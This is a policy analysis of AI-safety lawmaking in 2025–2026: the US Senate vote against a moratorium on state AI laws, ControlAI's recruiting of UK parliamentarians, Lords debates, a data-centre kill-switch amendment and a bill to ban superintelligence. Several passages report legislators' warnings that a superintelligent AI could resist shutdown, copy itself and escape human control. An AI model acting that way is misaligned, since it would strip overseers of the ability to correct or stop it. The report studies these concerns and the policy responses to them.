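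The Senate adopted the amendment to strike the moratorium on state AI laws at about 4.30 the next morning, during an all-night session of votes (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)). The vote was 99 to 1 (Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025)). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

The sponsors gave different reasons for opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. Cantwell wanted to protect state consumer laws and talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Markey said Congress had refused to sell out children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires" (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*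 (2025)). Republican dissenters cited deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

Hardly any of the debate over the ban on state AI laws was about extinction. The closest reference came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, who wrote that "humans are safe for now". She had voted in May for the tax bill containing the ban, and later admitted that she had not known it was there.

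The result also makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Democrats were united and Republicans held 53 seats, so the amendment needed only four Republican votes for a majority. Once Blackburn and enough others had decided, before the roll call, to vote for it, Cruz's remaining allies could not save the ban and had little reason to go on record against their own governors.

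Blocking the ban was easier than passing a law because the ban's opponents didn't need to agree on anything else. Blackburn could vote against it to protect Tennessee's laws, and Markey could cast the same vote to restrain technology companies. To pass a federal law, they would have had to agree on an agency, a threshold and a penalty, and on whether the law would override state laws. In most cases it would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature.

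The bill's urgency also worked against Cruz. Republican leaders wanted to finish before 4 July, and the tax bill later passed by only 51 to 50, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). They could not risk losing any senator over a provision that most voters had never heard of. A must-pass bill works well for a provision that nobody much minds, as Portman and Peters found in 2022, but if a few members whose votes are needed strongly oppose the provision, leaders can save the bill by dropping it.

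The outcome scale has no step for stopping a law, but the vote left every existing state AI law in force, a larger immediate effect than any of the AI bills had. Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn to add it to the defence act for 2026, but negotiators left it out. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and Congress ended the year without passing a federal one to replace them.

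## How ControlAI recruited UK parliamentarians, 2024–2026

The AI bills in Congress had only a few sponsors each. In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI spent more than a year recruiting legislators as supporters, one at a time, before any of them introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, it had 125 signatories to a statement that mentions human extinction in its first sentence.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. ControlAI first ran short campaigns on the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). Tallinn also helped found CSER, the Cambridge centre that provided the first secretariat for the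 APPG for Future Generations. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on recruiting UK parliamentarians.

### From a cold email to a speech

Leticia García Martínez led the recruiting and has published two accounts of it. In the earlier one, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she explains that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began emailing members ControlAI had no connection to. If they did not reply, she wrote again, because a busy member might answer only an email that arrived at the right moment. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague to meet next.

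A briefing lasted about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attended. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, according to her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She gave 126 of them to legislators in person and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent.

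She opened by showing members a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and letting them read the signatories' names, which included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As a stranger from a campaign group, she had little authority to claim herself that AI might kill everyone. She then explained why the signatories were worried. Engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers cannot fully explain how the systems work.

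She asked the member to sign only after this. ControlAI hoped that signatories would then speak or write in public, and finally act in Parliament through questions, debates, amendments and bills. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a signatory, wrote *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an article calling for an international agreement. ControlAI also wrote a bill and advertised on its website for a member to introduce it.

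### What signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes three claims:

1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, is beneficial, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
3. The UK can get the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

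A member can accept the first claim without believing that AI might cause extinction, because it is only about what other people have said. The second is stronger, since signatories agree that superintelligent AI "would" compromise security, not that it might. The third doesn't specify which systems the law should cover or what their developers would have to do. It is also a request for the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's policy.

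ControlAI asked members who signed only to let it show their name and photograph on its website. Signing does not commit them to speak, vote or support a particular bill. Because they did not have to join a registered group, ControlAI did not need officers from opposing parties or an annual meeting.

The statement does not mention a ban, so its 125 British signatories cannot all be counted as supporters of one. García Martínez writes that once members understood the subject, she could talk to them about prohibiting superintelligence, and ControlAI's later statement for German legislators explicitly asks for a prohibition. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in favour of a ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Some of them may not have signed the earlier British statement, which had 93 signatories at Westminster by May.

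### Who signed, and how fast

Most of the figures come from ControlAI, either directly or through a comparison of its campaign with eight others. The comparison was published in June 2026 by lgonza, a writer who uses only that name, and a co-author. According to the comparison, ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts and had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign then signed. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and the rest at Westminster.

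The meetings cannot account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 meetings were with different legislators who had yet to be persuaded, a signing rate of 48.5 per cent would give only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have already agreed with ControlAI or signed without a meeting. Some replied to an email, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that messages from constituents produced five to ten signatures.

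ControlAI's public list in May 2026 contained 120 different names, of whom 44 were MPs and 44 were peers. It did not give their parties. This is how the MPs divide by the party for which they won their seats in 2024:

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
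| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

The coalition is cross-party, but in the Commons it leans heavily towards Labour and smaller left-wing parties. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 signed, compared with about one in 40 Conservatives. Conservatives are much better represented among the peers who signed, who include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister.

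According to García Martínez, the first ten or so signatories were the hardest to recruit, because nobody wanted to go first. ControlAI then steadily increased the number to between 40 and 50 by giving more briefings. After that, she writes, growth sped up as signatories introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

The published totals support her account up to the end of 2025. In November ControlAI (2025) announced that it had gone from 85 supporters to 90 in less than a week. It passed 100 in the second week of December, according to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025). Recruitment then slowed to about five signatories a month until May 2026, from about eight a month in the year to December 2025. In July Fortune (2026) gave the total as more than 125 and described the Labour peer Luciana Berger as leading the campaign.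 ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the total as "over 125" in August.

Signing may have slowed because the most sympathetic members signed first and the rest were harder to persuade. ControlAI may also have put less effort into the statement once it had a bill to promote.

### What ControlAI thinks persuaded them

García Martínez found that between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met knew only a little about AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituency work, and some peers have none. Members welcomed the chance to ask what they called silly questions. Several told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits but that they seldom heard about its risks. Members valued information that their parties and committees had not given them, which is close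 to what Ringe and Victor's theory predicts.

She thinks the 2023 statement did more than any argument she made. She also used a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI's help, in which 79 per cent of the British public supported a UK regulator for AI. Members often asked to keep the newspaper articles she brought. She looked for points that members could repeat to constituents, such as AI being "grown, not built", because members who could not explain the campaign would be reluctant to join it.

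A member's party affected the meetings less than she had expected. It mattered more whether the member had studied computing, had worked on a related law or had a child employed in technology. After one member interrupted to ask what a single legislator could do, she suggested specific next steps earlier in later meetings.

These are the impressions of the person who ran the meetings, and ControlAI does not appear to have asked the members who refused why they did so. García Martínez also says that events helped, because sexualised deepfakes made some members doubt that existing law was adequate and rapid progress in AI made her warnings seem less remote. Some members were interested before ControlAI's campaign. Wera Hobhouse and Bambos Charalambous, who both signed, had been officers of the APPG for Future Generations.

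### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatories in 16 months was a good result. They chose eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting, and recorded how many supporters each had recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. They also rated how much each campaign asked of its supporters.

| Campaign (start) | Supporters | Period | Parliamentary staff | Size of request |
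|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | High |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | High |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum (2011) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Moderate |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 | Low |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Medium |
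| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | High |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Very low |
| Results UK, on international development (1986) | over 375 APPG members | 40 years | 6–8 | Low |
| The Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Moderate to high |

One comparison of campaigns calculates that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each member of its parliamentary staff. It found that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched ControlAI's speed, and both had more resources. ControlAI also started without any of the advantages the comparison looked for, such as founders with inside connections, celebrity supporters or existing public concern. The comparison concludes that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction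 from superintelligence.

Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. But the main weakness is in the arithmetic. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while those of the People's Pledge and the Big Ask include only MPs. Counting MPs alone changes the result:

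| Campaign | MPs recruited per year |
|---|---|
| The Big Ask | about 300 in its first year |
| People's Pledge | 87 |
| Zero Hour | 35 |
| ControlAI | 33 |

The Big Ask looks slower in the comparison because lgonza and the co-author averaged its signatures over the full three and a half years until the Climate Change Act passed, although MPs had finished signing the motion long before then. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez held her first briefings, lowers ControlAI's rate for all parliamentarians from 94 a year to 75.

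ControlAI looks better on signatures per member of staff, but it is not clearly the best. Zero Hour recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two parliamentary staff, or between 22 and 45 per staff member. The APPG for Future Generations, which is not in the comparison, worked on a very similar subject and added 52 members in 15 months with about one full-time post, or roughly 42 a year. However, joining a group commits a parliamentarian to less than signing a statement does.

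The ratings of how much each campaign asked of MPs are also debatable, because no simple scale can compare a policy commitment with a risk of ridicule. ControlAI's statement got a "high" rating although it contains no specific policy, and the Big Ask got "moderate to high" for a motion that called for a law cutting emissions by 3 per cent every year. But a call for climate action was familiar and popular in 2005, whereas MPs who signed a statement about extinction in early 2025 risked ridicule.

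It is also not clear that ControlAI lacked public support. In the comparison, a poll in which 61 per cent wanted an EU referendum counts as an advantage for the People's Pledge, but ControlAI's own poll found a larger majority for an AI regulator. However, the public did not already care about superintelligence in particular.

lgonza and the co-author picked the comparators by hand, and chose well-known campaigns that had been fairly successful. This probably made ControlAI look worse than it would have beside a random sample, which would include campaigns that recruited almost nobody. Two of the eight are of little use as comparators, since Greenpeace was recruiting voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign was recruiting councillors. The comparison also contains no budgets, so it cannot support a conclusion about cost-effectiveness.

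The 48.5 per cent figure covers only members who accepted a meeting about the dangers of AI, and they are likely to be more worried about it, or at least more curious, than those who ignored the email. Without knowing how many members ControlAI approached, nobody can work out what share of Parliament the method could win over. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that some signatories might have reached the same view anyway, and that a signature is not a change in policy. The comparison does show that a small team without connections could recruit about as many parliamentarians as some much better known campaigns, on a subject few members had considered.

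### Industry meetings with ministers

lgonza and the co-author also used official records to count meetings between ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530, of which 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), or about five a week. Industry voices at the department's AI meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while ControlAI had none, and only about one with ministers anywhere in government.

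The true number is higher, because ministers do not have to report informal conversations, and MPs and special advisers do not publish their meetings in the same way. But these meetings were about AI in general, and a discussion of data centres or hospital software may not have concerned superintelligence. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies they may have to regulate. lgonza and the co-author admit that the comparison is not like-for-like, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and the companies on ministers.

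The count shows that ControlAI had recruited few of the people who decide which bills the government will support, which is a limit of its method.

### Experiments on briefing legislators

The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured how much briefings changed legislators' support for bills in American state legislatures by randomly choosing which legislators to brief on which bill. With enough cases, the briefed and unbriefed legislators should be alike in every other way, so any difference in their support is probably due to the briefing.

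In the first of these studies, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer gave randomly chosen legislators research about pending bills. Cosponsorship rose to 60 per cent above its usual rate. One briefing was critical of its bill, and legislators who received it became less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill, so they were evidently responding to the content and not just to the attention.

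Zelizer then examined whether the effect spread to colleagues who had not been briefed. In two experiments with more than 2,000 observations, he found that legislators often followed colleagues with whom they normally talked, and did so late in the life of a bill. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he estimated that the indirect effect was about 60 per cent as large as the direct one. In his example, if 20 briefings were needed to win one cosponsor directly, 100 would win five among the legislators briefed and about three among their colleagues.

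This supports García Martínez's claim that interest spread from one parliamentarian to the next. But a different result is less encouraging for campaigners. One of Zelizer's experiments compared briefings by legislative staff with briefings by advocates, and the estimates appear in his *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018):

| Who gave the briefing | Rise in support among those briefed, in percentage points | After adjusting for differences between bills and legislators |
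|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | 16.7 | 4.4 |
| Advocates | 1.4 | 0.7 |

After the adjustment, neither effect is clearly different from zero. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might move an estimate, is 3.7 points for the staff figure and 3.6 for the advocates. *Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, reaches a similar conclusion. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did.

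ControlAI's staff are advocates, yet nearly half of the unconvinced politicians they met signed. Selection most likely explains the gap, since Zelizer's figures include legislators who had no interest in the subject, while ControlAI's include only people who agreed to a meeting. State legislators were also deciding whether to sponsor bills, which many already had views about, while British members were signing a general statement on a subject that was new to most of them. García Martínez may also have reduced the disadvantage of being an advocate by relying on the words of scientists and company heads instead of her own.

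ControlAI could measure its effect with a similar design by emailing a random half of the members who had not yet signed, then waiting three months before emailing the rest. The difference in signatures between the two halves would show how much the approach had achieved, and members who ignored the emails would no longer distort the result.

Research on Congress suggests why the first supporters were so hard to recruit. In *Cue-Taking in Congress* (2019), Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig studied letters in which members ask colleagues to support a bill. They found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups help a bill gain cosponsors early on, when members know little about it. ControlAI had no such connections, but the support of a former defence secretary such as Lord Browne may have reassured other parliamentarians as a respected interest group's endorsement would have.

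Signing up parliamentarians does not by itself change the law. Zelizer also tested group discussion in legislative caucuses, and one summary of that work is titled *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*.

### Arguments over the extinction message

Before ControlAI had any signatories, it showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, who told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because the experts had used it, and more than 100 legislators signed. ControlAI did not try a milder statement, which might have attracted more names.

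Some members suspected that the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings. This is a good reply to the charge of self-interest, but it does not show that the warnings are correct. Other members found the danger hard to believe because the AI they knew was unimpressive. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

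The investor Marc Andreessen has argued the opposite, that slowing AI "will cost lives" by delaying its benefits, as Friedman reported. Miotti replied that a ban on superintelligence would leave many specialised systems untouched. This answers the objection only if a regulator can tell a superintelligence from a specialised system before a developer has finished building it. DSIT told Friedman that existing rules already covered AI, but did not comment on extinction.

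People who share ControlAI's concern made more probing criticisms. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an article on the forum LessWrong by a member of ControlAI's team, argued that AI policy organisations had avoided talking about extinction out of misplaced caution. One reader replied that the campaign's results were unimpressive. He counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time, and pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion about AI chatbots that February. He also searched for statements about AI by five of the MPs. He found a speech on superintelligence by Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake, and either nothing or comments on other AI problems from the other four.

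Five MPs are too few to generalise from, but the comparison's figures support the same conclusion. lgonza and the co-author count 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, so at least 105 of the 125 signatories had not made one. The ControlAI writer replied that the article had claimed only that politicians would listen to talk of extinction, and that many experts had denied this. The head of a French organisation that does similar work added that he was impressed by the two Lords debates on superintelligence in January 2026.

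Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions from "real" ones. He argued that attention may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they must be convinced of the underlying danger to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. ControlAI's representative did not dispute that no such laws had been passed yet. He described the signatures as the start of a series of public actions, each more difficult and more important than the last.

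## What the UK coalition on superintelligence obtained in 2026

ControlAI's statement did not specify what law ministers should pass, but in January 2026 some peers who worked with the group began to make specific demands. In September a Labour MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The government refused to back the ban, but in November Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to seek an international agreement on AI through Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The coalition had asked him to use the presidency this way, though it wanted a stricter agreement.

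### Two debates in the Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January in Grand Committee, where peers meet away from the main chamber and do not vote. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had recently warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and Fairfax asked what ministers were doing about it. Hansard (2026) records that he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare. He asked the government to:

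- recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction;
- prevent anyone from developing it in the UK;
- champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, and only Zac Goldsmith explicitly repeated the call for a prohibition. Baroness Kidron was more worried that Britain was becoming dependent on American technology companies. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that systems like ChatGPT would ever reach human-level intelligence, and spoke about power cuts and flood warnings instead. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, said governments first needed to agree on what artificial general intelligence meant.

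The Conservative Baroness Harding suggested copying the Warnock committee, which had proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. She said Warnock had settled public opinion, although Parliament took six years after the report to pass a law. Her proposal appealed to peers who were worried about superintelligence but did not yet want to ban it.

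Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing bodies that oversee fields such as medicine and finance. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still deciding at which level to regulate. He thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one bill.

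Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, led the second debate in the main chamber on 29 January. He asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI. He argued that countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

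The ten peers who spoke before the minister were about evenly divided on a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Most of the doubters accepted that the danger was real. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. He wanted more money for safety testing and for research into "kill switches", which Britain could then offer to the world.

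Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, repeated the argument for regulating AI at the point of use. She said the government was prepared to take further action but would not speculate about legislation. Neither she nor Leong used the word "extinction". The debates had barely moved the government's position, since Lloyd had already said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" in a written answer the previous November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

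The speeches count as formal scrutiny, the third step on the outcome scale. ControlAI deserves more credit for some of them than for others. Fairfax first spoke about intelligent machines as a peer in his twenties and returned to the subject two years before this debate, so he might have raised it again without help. But his requests closely match the campaign's. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said she had learned from ControlAI's briefings that no technical solution was in sight.

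### A kill switch for data centres

In March Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a much narrower measure. With 11 co-sponsors, he tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on the clause and that the clause's supporters came from several parties.

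The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations creating "last-resort powers". According to the text ControlAI published in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, these powers would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reported that the powers were meant for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. They would not have taken effect until ministers made the regulations.

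This bill was a shrewd choice because the government had already given it parliamentary time, and an emergency power would cost AI companies nothing until an emergency happened. The idea could also attract opponents of a moratorium, such as Markham. In the first Lords debate, Goldsmith had asked whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do.

But the campaign's own account of the danger suggests that a kill switch might not work on a superintelligent system. Fairfax had told the Lords that such a system would not let anyone pull the plug, and Sobel later said one could copy itself and resist being turned off. If they are right, a kill switch would be useful mainly against weaker systems, or before a dangerous one had spread. It would also apply only within the UK, so a British minister could not use it to close a data centre in Virginia.

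ControlAI valued the clause partly because it would define superintelligence. The definition covered AI that could endanger national security on its own, escape human control and "upend international stability". The group thought this might become the first legal definition anywhere. Later campaigns could build on a definition in an Act even if ministers never used the power.

The Commons completed the cyber bill on 16 June, and the Lords began examining it in Grand Committee on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Supporters of a kill switch had to try again in the Lords, where Clement-Jones led a similar amendment, which the government rejected.

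The bill already covered government directions on national security. In August Lloyd tabled an amendment to its description of those directions, referring to "circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The bill also applied to data centres. Opponents of a separate AI power could therefore argue that it would duplicate these provisions. The best reply is that general cyber security powers might not clearly allow a minister to turn off an AI system that nobody had attacked, a case NC12 covered explicitly.

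### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule. He told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He presented the bill as a matter of sovereignty, saying the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

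ControlAI drafted the bill. The group's published version, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical words from the bill Sobel introduced.

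This definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is. But it does not require a system to be better than people at most things, so a narrow program that could disable police and army networks might qualify. A developer would also find it hard to know in advance whether a system met the definition, and finding out by experiment would be dangerous.

The draft addresses that difficulty by controlling "precursors", the things a developer would need or would probably produce on the way to superintelligence.

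| Precursor | What the draft names | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
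| Accelerants | AI that does AI research without a person approving each main stage | Ban it |

The draft makes it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately, to recklessly risk developing it, or to deploy or operate it. A person convicted of any of these offences could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would also have to confiscate the AI model, its training data and the equipment used to build it, and would normally have to order their destruction.

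The same penalties would apply to deliberate work on an accelerant, and this is probably the draft's most demanding provision. AI companies were already using AI to help build their next models. The draft would still allow this if a person set the aims and methods at every important stage, but it would ban laboratories from letting their systems run whole research projects.

The rules on skills would also cover some specialised systems. Under the draft, anyone who deliberately made an AI system materially better at independent hacking would be facilitating superintelligence. This would include a security firm that improved a system to find weaknesses in its clients' networks with their permission. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. The draft therefore allows action before superintelligence exists, but does so by criminalising some work that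 many people would consider useful.

Ministers would get powers to enforce the ban. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without the company watching. If a dangerous AI capability approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop the work, even to a company that had broken no law. Each direction could last up to six months, and ministers would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. These powers would go much further than NC12, which covered only emergency shutdowns.

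The offences cover work done in the UK and people who direct such work from elsewhere, but not projects carried out wholly abroad. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a British ban could not prevent superintelligence by itself. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries at least every six months and report to Parliament each year. This partly addresses Markham's objection that a one-sided ban would help hostile states. But the Home Secretary would not have to succeed, and the British ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, even if no other country had agreed to join.

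The draft also contains mistakes that government lawyers would have to correct. For example, the section that punishes developers for failing to take precautions cites a paragraph about reviewing an official assessment instead of the offence two paragraphs later. Such errors are easy to fix and mattered little while the bill had no prospect of passing.

The Commons listed the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. The listing did little to secure the bill's progress, because ballot bills come first and a single objection can block a bill that the House has no time to debate. The bill reached "text tabled", the fourth step on the outcome scale, and ControlAI deserves nearly all the credit for the text.

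### The letter to Burnham

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said it would not support a ban. But it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". ControlAI published the letter. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, former civil service head Robin Butler, former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Labour's John McDonnell. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

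The letter shows firmer support than ControlAI's earlier statement, because the letter endorsed a particular bill that the government opposed. It had over six times as many signatories as NC12 had co-sponsors, although peers could sign the letter but not sponsor a Commons amendment. The former ministers and Butler may have led civil servants to take it somewhat more seriously. The government did not change its answer on the ban.

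Others were asking for different laws at the same time. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the UN secretary-general asking for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He said this should be "not a ban on innovation", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Ministers who wanted to respond to public concern could choose from several proposals milder than Sobel's.

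### What the government did

On 19 October, while the cyber bill was still before Parliament, the government tabled its own AI clause. The coalition had already tried twice to amend the bill, and ministers had said six weeks earlier that they were exploring targeted measures.

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister about policy, that AI was at a "tipping point". His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He said this had come much closer in recent months.

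He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations. There was no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

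Burnham proposed that other countries agree to four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out the next day:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

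Burnham wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. Their summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chairman, and offered other countries the institute's help in testing models. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, although Downing Street did not say how much would go to each.

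| What members of the coalition had asked for | The government's position after Burnham's evidence |
|---|---|
| Public recognition of the risk of extinction | A warning of "significant harm" and possible loss of control; Downing Street's statement did not mention extinction |
| A ban on superintelligence in the UK | Refused in September |
| A treaty prohibiting superintelligence | A proposed compact to keep AI under human control |
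| Use of the G20 presidency | Promised, with AI at the top of the agenda |
| Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Companies asked to be open and to work with the AI Security Institute |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Clement-Jones's amendment rejected; the government's own AI clause tabled in October |

The G20 promise is the clearest match. It counts as a government commitment, the fifth step on the scale, but to a different kind of agreement from the one the coalition wanted. The four guardrails would allow a company to build superintelligence if it showed that people could still control it. Sobel's bill would forbid the attempt because he believes nobody knows how to keep that control. Governments that disagree about this could all sign a compact in favour of human control, much as MPs in the 1950s could agree on world government until they discussed who would run it.

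The cyber bill was close to passing. On 1 December Downing Street said the government "will pass" it and would add a promise to review whether its rules should cover government services. The statement did not mention Sobel's bill.

### How much was due to the campaign

The campaign made its requests before the government acted. In July, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that AI safety "must form part of" Britain's G20 presidency. The September letter repeated the request, and Burnham agreed to it in November. ControlAI had also called for binding rules well before AI became a leading political issue.

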